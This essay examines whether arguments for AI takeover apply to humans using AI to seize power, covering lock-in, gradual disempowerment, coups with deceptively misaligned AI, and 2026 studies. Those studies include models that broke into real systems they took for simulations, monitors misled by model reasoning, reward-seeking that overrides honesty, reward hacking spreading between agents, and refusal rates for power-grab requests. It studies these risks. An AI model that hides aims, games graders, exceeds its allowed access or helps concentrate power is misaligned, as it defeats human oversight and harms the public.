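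Tarsney's way of predicting behaviour assumes total ignorance of an agent's goals, so it doesn't transfer to people either. Colleagues, biographers and voters all have evidence of what presidents and company founders want. The evidence suggests that most people don't want to rule the world. Thorstad attributes this partly to the small chance of success, but also to most people finding world domination unappealing.

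The original claim was that *almost every* capable agent would seek power. For a human takeover, however, a much weaker claim can replace it, that *at least one* person with access to the AI would try to seize power. A theory of rational choice could support the original claim without any information about particular agents, but the weaker claim depends on who has access and how many people do.

Suppose each person with access has a 2% chance of trying, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n people tries is 1 − 0.98^n. For 10 people this is 18%, and for 200 people it is 98%. Even if almost everyone is trustworthy, a large enough group will probably contain someone who isn't.

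But wider access also removes the exclusive lead that makes success likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability s, independently of other attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.02s)^n:

| People with access | At least one tries | Chance that an attempt succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 20% | 3.9% |
| 200 | 98% | 20% | 55% |
| 200 | 98% | 1% | 3.9% |
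| 200 | 98% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Giving 20 times as many people access leaves the risk of a successful takeover unchanged if each attempt becomes 20 times less likely to succeed. A larger drop makes wider access safer, and a smaller one makes it more dangerous. The drop might be large if the 200 people belong to rival companies and countries, each with AI that can oppose the others. It might be close to zero if they are 200 officials of one government sharing a single system, because the people outside the group would be just as defenceless as before.

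Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose there is a 50% chance that norms against seizing power are so strong that nobody tries, and a 50% chance that they are weak and each person has a 4% chance of trying. Each person's overall chance of trying is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of 200 people tries drops from 98% to 50%.

One also couldn't estimate the 2% by surveying the general public. MacAskill expects the people most likely to become global dictators to tend towards sadism, narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. He also expects more efforts to hold on to power because they have been so common in history. His examples include religious persecution in Tudor England, Stalin's purges and several recent governments that entrenched themselves. This record is better evidence about leaders who already rule and want to stay than about engineers or executives who would have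 to take power from someone else, so 2% could be far too low for a head of state.

### Warning

According to Carlsmith, a misaligned AI with sufficiently long-term objectives might behave well for years after its deployment, because open power-seeking would not yet be worth the risk. This is the basis for expecting a takeover without warning, but waiting this way requires a lot of coherence. The system has to keep the same aim and hide it through every conversation and task until the right moment arrives. An AI whose goals change with the context would reveal its aim or stop pursuing it.

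A human can conceal an ambition for decades, but acting on it is harder to conceal because other people have to help. If ten people know of a plot and each has a 1% chance of exposing it in any month, it has about a 9% chance of staying secret for two years. If AI takes over the work of eight of them and exposes nothing itself, that chance rises to 62%. So a human takeover would probably give more warning than one by a single deceptive AI, but the difference shrinks as AI replaces the accomplices. An AI company that keeps records of how customers use its systems could still discover a plot that no human conspirator betrays, unless its own leaders are the plotters.

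The warning signs would also differ. Carlsmith expects misaligned AI to cause smaller incidents, such as stealing money, before it causes large ones, and he thinks the smaller incidents would lead to recalls, new laws and better safety standards. An AI that helps a principal seize power has not malfunctioned. Testing it for hidden goals will reveal none, and the evidence will be in how people act, such as a leader insisting that government AI answer only to the leader's office.

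People can also see a warning and fail to act. Carlsmith compares the problem to climate change, where clear evidence has not led to enough action. An elected leader who dismantles the checks on executive power does so mostly in public, and supporters may welcome each step. Weaker secrecy therefore helps mainly when the people who learn of the danger agree that it is a danger and can still act.

### Permanence

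Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Assadi, defines *lock-in* as civilisation entering a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, or getting onto a course that leads to one. They judge lock-in to be reasonably likely this century, and at least as likely as human extinction. Their judgement relies on the arrival of AI that can do most of what people do.

A coherent AI would be well suited to permanent rule because, unlike a human ruler, it need not die or change its goals. Death has always limited how long one person's values can dominate, and Stead and Hobbs point out that leadership has often changed because a leader died or a society's values shifted. MacAskill accepts that a dictator could also later give up power, but he thinks someone who never has to hear an opposing argument is unlikely to reflect very much.

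Human rule can therefore become permanent only if something enforces the founder's wishes after the founder dies or changes their mind. MacAskill's main candidate is an AI whose goal is to enforce a constitution. Its owners could keep copies of the original system in several places and use them to check whether later versions had drifted. He compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution meant.

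But a system that enforces one constitution for centuries is a coherent AI, even if a human wrote the constitution. This route to permanence therefore depends on AI coherence, the assumption that the human principal was supposed to replace. An AI with unstable goals could enforce the constitution only if something kept correcting it, and that corrector would also have to keep following the founder's wishes.

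Lock-in also requires very reliable enforcement. If enforcement has a 1% chance of breaking down in any year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century and a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. Such a regime could dominate several generations, but it would not be locked in.

MacAskill and Assadi answer that a ruler doesn't need permanent control from the start. A dictator who is secure for only 10 years could use them to become secure for another 20, and during those 20 years could gain the AI that makes the regime permanent. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how the risk changes from one period to the next. Suppose each period is twice as long as the last. If the regime has a 10% chance of falling in every period, it will fall eventually, though it has a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, or more than 10,000 years. If the chance of falling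 halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling. So the argument requires each period of security to make the next one safer.

New technology could plausibly have this effect. MacAskill mentions much longer lifespans, digital imitations of a ruler, and the power to design the values of future citizens, who would then have no wish to rebel. He and Assadi also describe a form of lock-in that requires neither a dictator nor a coherent AI. If groups settle other star systems, and these are much easier to defend than to attack, the first division of territory could last indefinitely. All of this is far more speculative than the claim that AI could help a ruler stay in office for another decade.

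Few political arrangements have lasted more than a few centuries, which is some evidence against permanent rule. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. The comparison shows that past change doesn't rule out a stable future, but it gives no reason to think society will settle as the ball does. Only the claim about long rule, perhaps for the rest of a leader's life, clearly shifts from AI to humans. Permanent rule would still require a coherent enforcer or technology that nobody has built.

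Another problem arises if the founder changes their mind. An AI loyal to the founder will enforce the new wishes, so the original regime was never permanent, while an AI loyal to the original constitution will resist, so the founder has lost control of it.

### Extinction

Tarsney gives several reasons why a superhuman AI's success might be catastrophic. People would lose their power over the future, which may be catastrophic in itself. The AI's final goal might be incompatible with human survival, for example if it converts all the matter in the solar system into paperclips. Or the AI might kill people to ensure they could never threaten it.

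The paperclip case becomes very unlikely when a human supplies the goal. Even a cruel or greedy ruler will almost always have ambitions that require someone to stay alive, at least the ruler. An AI that works on one assigned task at a time also has no reason to convert a solar system into paperclips or any other product.

The AI could still take an instruction too literally. Thorstad discusses computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of an AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone on Earth tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would do this, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. An answer in a conversation is weak evidence of how a system would act, but it shows that current AI can understand the unstated limits on such an instruction. An AI that misread instructions this badly would also be a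 poor assistant, and a principal would probably notice the problem on a smaller task first.

Humans have often killed people to remove a threat, even without AI, so war and mass murder remain risks, as forms of misuse. A struggle for a decisive advantage could lead to nuclear war, and MacAskill thinks a world dictator would be more likely than an average person to do terrible things, such as torturing enemies for entertainment.

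Even so, extinction is a much stronger claim than mass death. A war that killed 99% of the world's people would leave more than 80 million alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, survival, adaptation and recovery would all fail, given that people live in many places and in different circumstances. A hostile AI with a stable goal could be part of the explanation, because it might keep looking for survivors, which a ruler who has won a war has little reason to do.

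The verdict is "mostly fails" rather than "fails" because a few people may want everyone dead. MacAskill and Moorhouse list new bioweapons among the dangers of rapid technological progress. A group that used AI to develop one would not need a decisive strategic advantage or an AI with goals. This danger has little to do with takeover, though, because the group would not be trying to rule anyone.

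### Gradual loss of influence

The conclusion that people could gradually lose influence does not depend on AI being coherent, because no agent has to pursue that outcome. Kulveit and colleagues describe how companies that replace workers with AI can grow richer and have an incentive to use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further replacement. People who want to resist then have less money and find it harder to organise. Every AI system involved may be doing exactly what its owner asked, which is why Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this.

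If employers give AI 5% of the work that people still do each year, people will do about 21% of today's work after thirty years. Most people could lose their bargaining power this way without any employer deciding that they should, through a series of small decisions to save money.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which sorts AI dangers by their features, classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the product of many agents. The process is neither misuse, since nobody intends the harm, nor the misalignment of a coherent AI. The paper does not specify how competent the AI systems are. Execution error would slow the process, since employers keep people for work that AI does badly, but AI can replace people in many jobs without being good at everything.

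The main objection applies whether or not the AI is coherent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people who delegate decisions to AI may keep the right to overrule it, the option of replacing it, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Delegation permanently disempowers them only if they lose all realistic ways of taking power back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, finds that they all assume AI progresses without interruption while people's influence declines. In one account it discusses, people hand over the running of society without ever challenging the AI systems.

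It is fair to ask for this missing step. People who lose their jobs and savings usually protest, and the losses would happen slowly enough for elections to intervene. Kulveit and colleagues supply part of the step, because in their account the growing power of AI companies weakens the institutions that could respond. Whether that would happen faster than voters and governments would react is an empirical question that neither side has settled. The conclusion is just as plausible with incoherent AI as with coherent AI, and in that sense it stands.

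### Carlsmith's argument with a human principal

Carlsmith's six premises show how the replacements fit together. In his 2021 report he gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | Stays, although skill at assigned tasks is now enough |
| Incentives | 80% | Stays, with the addition that some principal gains a large lead |
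| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | Goes. Instead: a principal with access tries to take control |
| Power-Seeking | 65% | Goes. Instead: the AI complies |
| Disempowerment | 40% | Changes to: other people fail to stop it |
| Catastrophe | 95% | Stays, but needs a new defence |

Carlsmith's figures multiply to about 5%, an estimate he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. The lowest and highest inputs he thought worth testing give about 1% and about 40%. These numbers are mainly of historical interest, since he chose them before the current generation of AI systems existed. They also can't be carried over to the new argument, because he explicitly left out scenarios in which AI empowers the wrong people. Any risk from human takeover therefore comes on top of his estimate.

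The new premises need their own probabilities. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 50% chance that ten people gain exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's. If they do, the earlier calculation gives an 18% chance that at least one of them tries to take control. If there is then an 80% chance that the AI complies and a 20% chance that other people fail to stop the attempt, the chance of a successful takeover is 0.5 × 0.18 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 1.4%. For someone who thinks that at least one of the ten would almost certainly try, it is about 8%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on what a handful of people would do, and research into AI goals doesn't help predict that.

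Better alignment lowers the risk in Carlsmith's version, because fewer systems seek power in unintended ways, but raises it in the human version, because the AI is more likely to comply unless developers also train it to refuse unlawful orders. On average, the 24 models in *PowerBench* refused 41% of requests to take power from a whole society. But the average matters less than the most obedient model a principal can get, and a principal who controls the training can remove the refusals.

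For "other people fail to stop it" to be true, soldiers, officials, courts, voters, rival companies and foreign governments would all have to be unable or unwilling to stop the takeover. In Carlsmith's original premise, humanity faces AI systems that nobody controls, so most people have a common interest in resisting. When a human leads the takeover, some of those people will side with the leader.

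Carlsmith was 95% confident in the final premise because he was considering a future in which almost no human has any power and nobody intended that. A human takeover leaves at least one person in charge. MacAskill and Assadi observe that a world under a stable dictator could be anywhere from the worst possible to the best possible, depending on what the dictator wanted. MacAskill's view of the kind of person who becomes a dictator makes good outcomes less likely, but 95% looks too high for a human takeover unless one also assumes that the regime is permanent and harmful.

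How harmful a lock-in must be to count as an existential catastrophe depends on the definition. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about MacAskill and Assadi's paper, suggests that many lock-ins would leave the world less than 10% as good as it could have been, and would count as existential catastrophes in their own right. MacAskill and Assadi are more interested in milder cases. They imagine a world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction but make civilisation 5% less valuable for ever, by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. They reckon this government would do more harm than good, although a 5% loss is far too small to count as a catastrophe under Carlsmith's sixth premise.

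## Could control pass from the human to the AI?

In the calculation with a human principal, every successful attempt counted as a human takeover, provided the AI complied. But an AI that complies while a human seizes power may stop complying afterwards, or the ruler may still sign every order while the AI makes the decisions. Apparent misuse can then end in the loss of control that the original takeover argument predicted.

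### Seizing power with an AI that has aims of its own

In the Forethought report on coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not assume that developers have solved alignment. They think someone could unwittingly attempt a coup with *deceptively misaligned* AI systems, which hide aims of their own. The coup might succeed for a time, until the systems seized power for themselves. People would be less likely to use the systems for a coup if the misalignment were obvious.

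Testing an AI gives a would-be ruler little assurance that it is loyal. Rejecting every system that disobeys leaves only those that are loyal or good at seeming loyal, and the tests don't show how many there are of each.

A commenter on the report argued that attempting a coup would also make it much easier for misaligned AI to take over. The leader has to trust AI systems with enough power to overcome everyone else, and can't easily have people supervise them, because most people oppose the plan. The officials who might refuse an unlawful order are also the ones who might notice an AI disobeying.

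The same commenter thought that if the AI systems then handed power to the leader, alignment had probably gone well, since they could have kept the power. Another participant replied that misaligned systems might go on finding a human leader useful while they gained more power. How much a handover should reassure the leader depends on how patient a disloyal AI would be. Suppose there was a 20% chance beforehand that the AI had hidden aims, and that a loyal AI always hands over power:

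| Chance that a disloyal AI hands over power for now | Chance that the AI is disloyal, given that it did |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 100% | 20% |

An AI that wanted something soon would have little reason to wait, so handing power to the human is good evidence that an AI has no such short-term goal. But an AI with a patient long-term plan would hand over power just as a loyal one would, so the handover is no evidence against such a plan. This danger therefore requires the coherence that many people doubt AI will have, and anyone who rejects the standard takeover argument because of that doubt should mostly discount this one too.

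### Direction in name only

A ruler who delegates too much can also lose control to AI that has no long-term aims. Suppose a president reviews one decision a minute for ten hours a day, or 600 in total. If the AI systems that run the ministries make 60,000 decisions a day, the president sees 1% of them. A random sample of that size would be enough to reveal a widespread problem. If 5% of all decisions went against the president's wishes, the sample would include about 30 of them every day. But if the AI systems choose which decisions the president reviews, the president might never see any of that 5%.

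Control can pass to the AI even if the AI isn't trying to gain power. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), an essay by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses AI systems whose main goal is to do well in training and evaluations, for example by getting a high score on the current task. Redwood warns that these "fitness-seekers" will produce "Potemkin work", which is good only in the ways that somebody is likely to check. The essay's main example is safety research, but political strategy is at least as hard to check. A president with such advisers would be choosing among plans that look good to presidents but may not work.

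People can also lose control of an AI by changing their minds. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call an AI *statically* aligned with someone if its goals match that person's current goals, and *dynamically* aligned if they will keep matching as the person's goals change. If a leader gives a ten-year project to an AI that is only statically aligned, but has second thoughts in the third year, the leader has lost control of it. The same is true of a founder who wants to change a constitution that the AI keeps enforcing.

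A human who delegates to an AI keeps control as long as a new instruction would still change what happens. Someone who lets an agent manage a flat for years without reading the accounts still controls the flat if they can dismiss the agent with one phone call. A ruler who has an AI run the ministries has weaker control if no human remembers how to run them, because dismissing the AI would leave the ruler without a government.

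### Power-seeking without a single goal

In reply to objections like Grace's, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that planning, or habits that training selects for their usefulness, can be enough for an AI to seek power for itself, even without one coherent goal. They argue that a neural network can learn to plan internally even through *model-free reinforcement learning*, a kind of training in which a system learns which actions have led to reward in which situations. The objection comes partly from the impression that such training rules out planning. They also cite a mathematical result that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions (rules that score an AI's behaviour).

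This reply is several steps short of showing that an AI would take over. The mathematical result concerns the best possible behaviour under a given rule, and a collection of habits may be far from optimal. Training also reinforces only what an AI has tried, and no AI has been rewarded for taking over the world. An AI that has often done better with more computing power may have learned to obtain it, but that falls far short of disempowering humanity. An AI that plans could look further ahead, but a limited task may require only limited power.

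Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung claim only that the argument is credible, and say that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence. They accept that AI systems without a coherent goal, or with goals limited in time and space, may be less drawn to extreme power-seeking, though nobody has confirmed this in complex environments. They fall back on a comparison with aliens who could enslave humanity and whose intentions nobody can predict. People would have good reason to fear these aliens even if every theory about their goals was wrong. The comparison supports caution, but it assumes that the aliens already have overwhelming power and can act together, which is part of what the argument has to show about incoherent AI.

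Redwood Research tries to supply some of the missing steps. It considers fitness-seekers notably safer than AI systems with one shared long-term plan, because they are easy to satisfy and a copy that wants a high score on its own task would report another copy to get it. But this also makes them easy to win over. They could be useful to a human trying to seize power, and equally useful to a rival who makes them a better offer.

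Redwood also expects their motives to be unstable. One copy might adopt an ambitious goal, perhaps by chance or because someone gave it an ambitious task, and pass the goal to others through shared memory. If each of a million copies has a one-in-a-million chance of doing this on a given day, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. How far the goal then spreads depends on how many others each copy passes it to. If the average is 0.5, the goal will reach about two copies on average before it dies out, but if each copy passes it to two others, it can spread to all of them. A principal with a long-term political project would be giving the AI the kind of ambitious task that Redwood describes.

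Finally, Redwood argues that a vastly more capable fitness-seeker might disempower people because that would be the most reliable way to guarantee its score. Separate copies would have to cooperate, and Redwood thinks they probably could. Redwood calls the whole analysis inherently speculative, and this last argument depends on capabilities far beyond those of current systems.

### What the failures of 2026 show about goals

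Barak's impression was that current models fail in ways related to their task rather than by pursuing a hidden goal. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* he calls this *bounded misalignment*. If he is right, AI systems can monitor one another, because the monitor and the system it watches share no hidden aim. If each monitor misses half of all violations, five independent monitors would together miss about 3%, but five that secretly shared the offender's aim could miss them all.

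Barak gives no precise definition, and he mentions the rival view that models already scheme too well for anyone to notice. Four pieces of evidence from 2026 bear on this disagreement.

The first is a set of four accidents, covering seven test runs, in which Anthropic's Claude models gained access to the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic published an assessment of them in September. Each model had to retrieve a piece of secret information from a practice target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. They worked for 10 to 34 hours in each run.

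Anthropic found two faults in the models' behaviour. They explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they continued the task when doing so could harm someone. Claude Mythos 5 was the worst case. Researchers showed the evidence from its run to fresh copies of the model, one piece at a time, and the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

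The researchers also restarted the run from various points with small changes. A reminder to stay within the assigned task stopped the model 90% of the time when given immediately before the next step, but only 40% of the time when given three steps earlier. When told outright that the system was real, the model always gave up its original approach, although in 22% of cases it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

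All this suggests that the models were pursuing their assigned task, and Anthropic found no goals beyond it, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. But this doesn't rule out hidden goals. Anthropic filtered about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, which would find similar incidents but miss a hidden goal that showed up in other ways. The models' own explanations are also weak evidence. In July, Anthropic accepted that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, but it withdrew that explanation in September. Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when told that the operators would not read them, compared with 13% otherwise.

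The incidents show that AI monitoring can fail without collusion. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Without access to that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Several monitors that accept the same bad argument will fail together, even if none of them has an aim of its own.

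Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for a more general motive, which is to do whatever the model believes its *grader*, the process that scores its output, will reward. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They used invented documents to teach one copy of each version that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and to teach another copy the reverse. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

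| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. A model can seek approval in many different tasks, so this motive is broader than persistence with one assignment, but it need not be a long-term goal. The model may want approval for its own sake or use it to protect some other objective, and the experiment does not separate the two. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that seeks approval only as a means has no reason to keep pleasing graders who can no longer affect what it cares about. The difference would be crucial to a ruler who had put such an AI in charge of the army, because the ruler might no longer be able to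 affect what the AI cares about.

Misbehaviour can also spread between AI systems. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents on programming problems. Each problem included a faulty test that an agent could pass only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. In the first experiment, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in a shared record also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work and 7% of those working alone. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

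The cheating spread without a common plan, since each agent was working on its own problem. Catching the cheats did not stop the spread. An AI reviewer rejected nearly all of them, but about a third of the agents that saw them cheated anyway. However, the habit often did not last. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The figure fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

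Vaid's results support Redwood's worry that misbehaviour can pass from one AI to another, but they give little support to the idea that an ambitious goal would persist as it passed between AIs. The experiments also involved only programming, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat.

The last piece of evidence is Anthropic's judgement of the risk as a whole. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If they did have it, the company thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so it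 was not an independent test of the models. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but made no redactions.

Anthropic's argument relies partly on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If no model could yet succeed in a takeover, the absence of attempts is weak evidence about their goals, because a model waiting for a better chance to carry out its plan might behave as well as one with no plan. Barak's description still fits the four pieces of evidence better than a hidden plan does, because the failures researchers have found mostly concern the task or its reward. Those failures also show that a model can override its principal's limits without a plan of its own.

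### Three questions for mixed cases

Some people doubt that human takeover is worth distinguishing from AI takeover. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post by the person who wrote 80,000 Hours' profile on power concentration, reports two of their reasons. The first is that most takeovers would involve power-seeking by both humans and AI, so the two kinds would be hard to tell apart at the time. The second is that either kind would destroy most of the value of the future.

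The distinction still matters to anyone who might reverse the outcome. A human ruler can die, lose supporters or have a change of heart, and none of this need be true of an AI that has taken control. Three questions help to classify a mixed case:

- Who chose the aim?
- Who could still stop it?
- Who holds power afterwards?

The answers can change over time. In one hypothetical case, a president puts AI systems in charge of the country's ministries in 2031 and instructs them to keep postponing the next election. They must also ignore any later order to hold it, in case rivals force the president to give one. Every morning, software gives the same instructions to a fresh set of AI systems. By 2036 the president wants to hold the election and retire, but the systems refuse. The officials who used to run the ministries have left, and switching the systems off would stop pensions, hospitals and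 the electricity supply.

| Question | 2031 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the aim? | The president | The president, who no longer wants it |
| Who could still stop it? | The president, by rewriting the instruction, or the officials, by taking back the work | Nobody, without shutting down essential services |
| Who holds power afterwards? | The president | In practice, the AI systems |

In 2031 this is misuse that concentrates power in the president's hands. By 2036 control has passed to the AI. The systems are now misaligned with the president, although they are still following the president's original instruction and have never had a long-term goal of their own. If the officials had stayed, they could have taken over the ministries in 2036 and held the election, and the president's only problem would have been AI systems that disobeyed.

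It is harder to say when control passed. Between 2031 and 2036 the president never asked the systems to do anything they would have refused, so the president may have lost the power to stop them years before finding out. The president could have known only by giving an order the systems might refuse, while there were still officials who could take over if the systems ignored it.

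## Match safeguards to the risks that remain

A safeguard that keeps an AI under its principal's control can put everyone else at greater risk from the principal. If developers had trained the AI in that example to follow the president's latest order, even when it conflicted with earlier ones, the president could have held the election in 2036 and retired. But the training would not have helped the voters of 2031, and a president who never wanted to retire could have kept postponing elections for life.

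### When better alignment helps the wrong person

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe this as a trade-off between misalignment and misuse. Because large-scale misuse requires an AI that reliably obeys, research that makes AI more obedient may raise the risk of misuse while lowering the risk of AI takeover.

They don't think this is true by definition. In principle, developers could align an AI with the interests of everyone it might affect, which would leave no outsiders for its users to exploit. But alignment techniques work for almost any aim, so anyone with enough access to the model can use them again to replace its goals. The necessary access depends on the technique:

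| Technique | How it works | Who could turn it to misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People compare a model's answers, and training moves the model towards the ones they prefer | Anyone who can retrain the model |
| Constitutional AI | Similar, but a language model gives the feedback | Anyone who can retrain the model |
| Representation engineering | Developers change the model's internal activity directly, for example to make it more honest | The developer, or anyone with a full copy of the model |

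Training with feedback usually aims to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make it more useful to everyone, including people with bad intentions. Harmlessness limits what those people can do with the model, but a little further training can remove it. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced the method, warns that it makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

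Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it likely that some influential alignment techniques increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they call the question speculative and examine only a few techniques. They don't conclude that developers should give up on alignment, because the lower risk of AI takeover may outweigh the added risk of misuse.

Another of their points matters more to people who doubt that AI will be coherent. A highly capable AI that steadily pursued the goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed. An AI without lasting goals would not try to take over, but it would not resist misuse in this way either, so anyone who got around its training could use it. An AI that did resist would bring the danger described in the standard takeover argument, because it would stop people from changing its goals.

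Some measures should help against both risks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest *robustness* research, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when it receives unusual or deliberately misleading input. They also suggest *AI control*, a set of methods for limiting the damage an AI can do even if it works against its operators. How much either helps against misuse depends on who applies it. For example, a ruler could use robustness research to prevent others from persuading a loyal AI to switch sides.

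They find social measures more promising, such as independent risk assessments before a model's release, clear liability for harm, checks on customers' identities, and less of a race between companies and between countries. None of these makes AI more obedient to anyone, so there is little reason to expect them to reduce one risk by increasing the other. These measures should also do more against misuse than against a sudden AI takeover. A sufficiently powerful AI that set out to disempower humanity could ignore the law, but a human who wants to misuse AI still needs to get access, avoid notice and obtain whatever else the plan requires.

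### Refusal by the model

The most direct safeguard against a human aim is an AI that refuses to serve it. *PowerBench* measures refusal with 576 requests for help in shifting power. It also includes 192 requests that shift no power but that a cautious model might decline, such as a request to explain how a type of scam works. It tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese developers.

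| What the user wants | Average share refused |
|---|---|
| To gain power that nobody else loses | 3.1% |
| To reduce someone else's power | 14.5% |
| To take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Something sensitive that shifts no power | 20.3% |

These low figures are not alarming in themselves, because the requests involve no harmful or illegal methods and wanting power can be as ordinary as wanting a promotion that would displace one's boss. Models refused only 14% of requests to take power from an individual but 41% of requests to take it from a whole society, and this difference is more informative. Refusals showed no such rise for sensitive requests that shift no power, so the models seem to respond to something about large power grabs.

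The models' average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to about 35%. Models that refused many power grabs also tended to refuse many other sensitive requests, so general caution probably explains much of the difference between models. The researchers tested the models with reasoning switched off, and a preliminary check on eight models suggests that reasoning makes them refuse less.

*The Dictatorship Eval* describes an experiment from March 2026 with more sinister requests. Hall gave five models 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian governments, at six levels of difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most, Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80%.

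At the hardest level, Hall asked five models for a routine change to a program whose code made its authoritarian purpose obvious, and all five complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for instance, fixed a bug in a social credit database without raising concerns about the database's purpose. Other AI models scored the answers, and Hall had not yet compared their scores with human judgements. Newer models may also detect such purposes more often.

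The result about code is worrying because a human using an erratic AI for a long plan would divide the work into small tasks. This makes the AI's errors manageable, but it also gives the AI less reason to object to any one task. Hall thinks models should at least be able to recognise what they are helping to build, even though people disagree about what the models should do then.

*PowerBench* cites AI developers' published rules, such as Anthropic's against helping to concentrate power illegitimately and OpenAI's against eroding civic participation. Hall's results show that AI behaviour can fall far short of these rules. The rules are also hard to write. Forethought recommends training AI to follow the law, but points out that some steps towards a coup may be legal.

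Erratic behaviour makes refusal a much weaker safeguard, because a person can keep asking until the model complies. If a model refuses nine requests in ten, and its answers are independent, the chance that it refuses ten in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%. For a 90% chance of refusing all ten, it would have to refuse each of them about 99% of the time. Asking again doesn't help if the model consistently refuses that particular request. Neither experiment measured whether models keep refusing when a request is repeated. *PowerBench* sent each request once, and Hall used a setting that makes a model's answers as repeatable as possible.

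An imperfect refusal is much more useful if somebody investigates the request afterwards. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer who is considering using an American model. If the worst outcome is a refusal, the officer may as well try, but the risk that a request would expose the whole operation could be a strong deterrent.

Let r be the chance that the model refuses a request, and d the chance that a refusal leads to an investigation that ends the attempt. Someone who keeps asking will eventually get help with probability (1 − r) / (1 − r + rd), if the tries are independent:

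| Model refuses | No refusal is followed up | 20% of refusals end the attempt | 50% of refusals end the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of requests | 100% | 36% | 18% |
| 99% of requests | 100% | 5% | 2% |

This protects the public only if the reports reach somebody the requester doesn't control. They pose little threat to a company leader who receives the company's security reports, or who can order staff to train a version that never refuses.

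### Oversight from outside

Barak thinks relying on a model's character to prevent concentration of power is "doomed to fail". One reason is that a model usually has too little information to recognise a power grab. A human official can go home, talk to a neighbour and read the news, while an AI on a classified network may be given only what its task requires. Armed forces also need systems that follow clear rules, so they will press developers for models that refuse less. And Barak would not want to give an AI the autonomy to leak classified information as a whistleblower, even though he believes Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance were good for civil liberties.

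Human subordinates who have restrained rulers often did so without seeing the whole plan. A soldier doesn't need much context to refuse to fire on a peaceful crowd, and refusing takes much less autonomy than leaking secrets.

But soldiers and officials also remember last month's orders and talk to colleagues, so they can recognise wrongdoing that no single order reveals. An AI that starts each task afresh cannot do this, so its refusal is most useful against plainly unlawful orders and much less useful against a gradual weakening of checks in which each step looks routine. Barak's argument is a good reason not to make refusal the last defence, but it doesn't justify leaving it out. He considers good character an important part of alignment.

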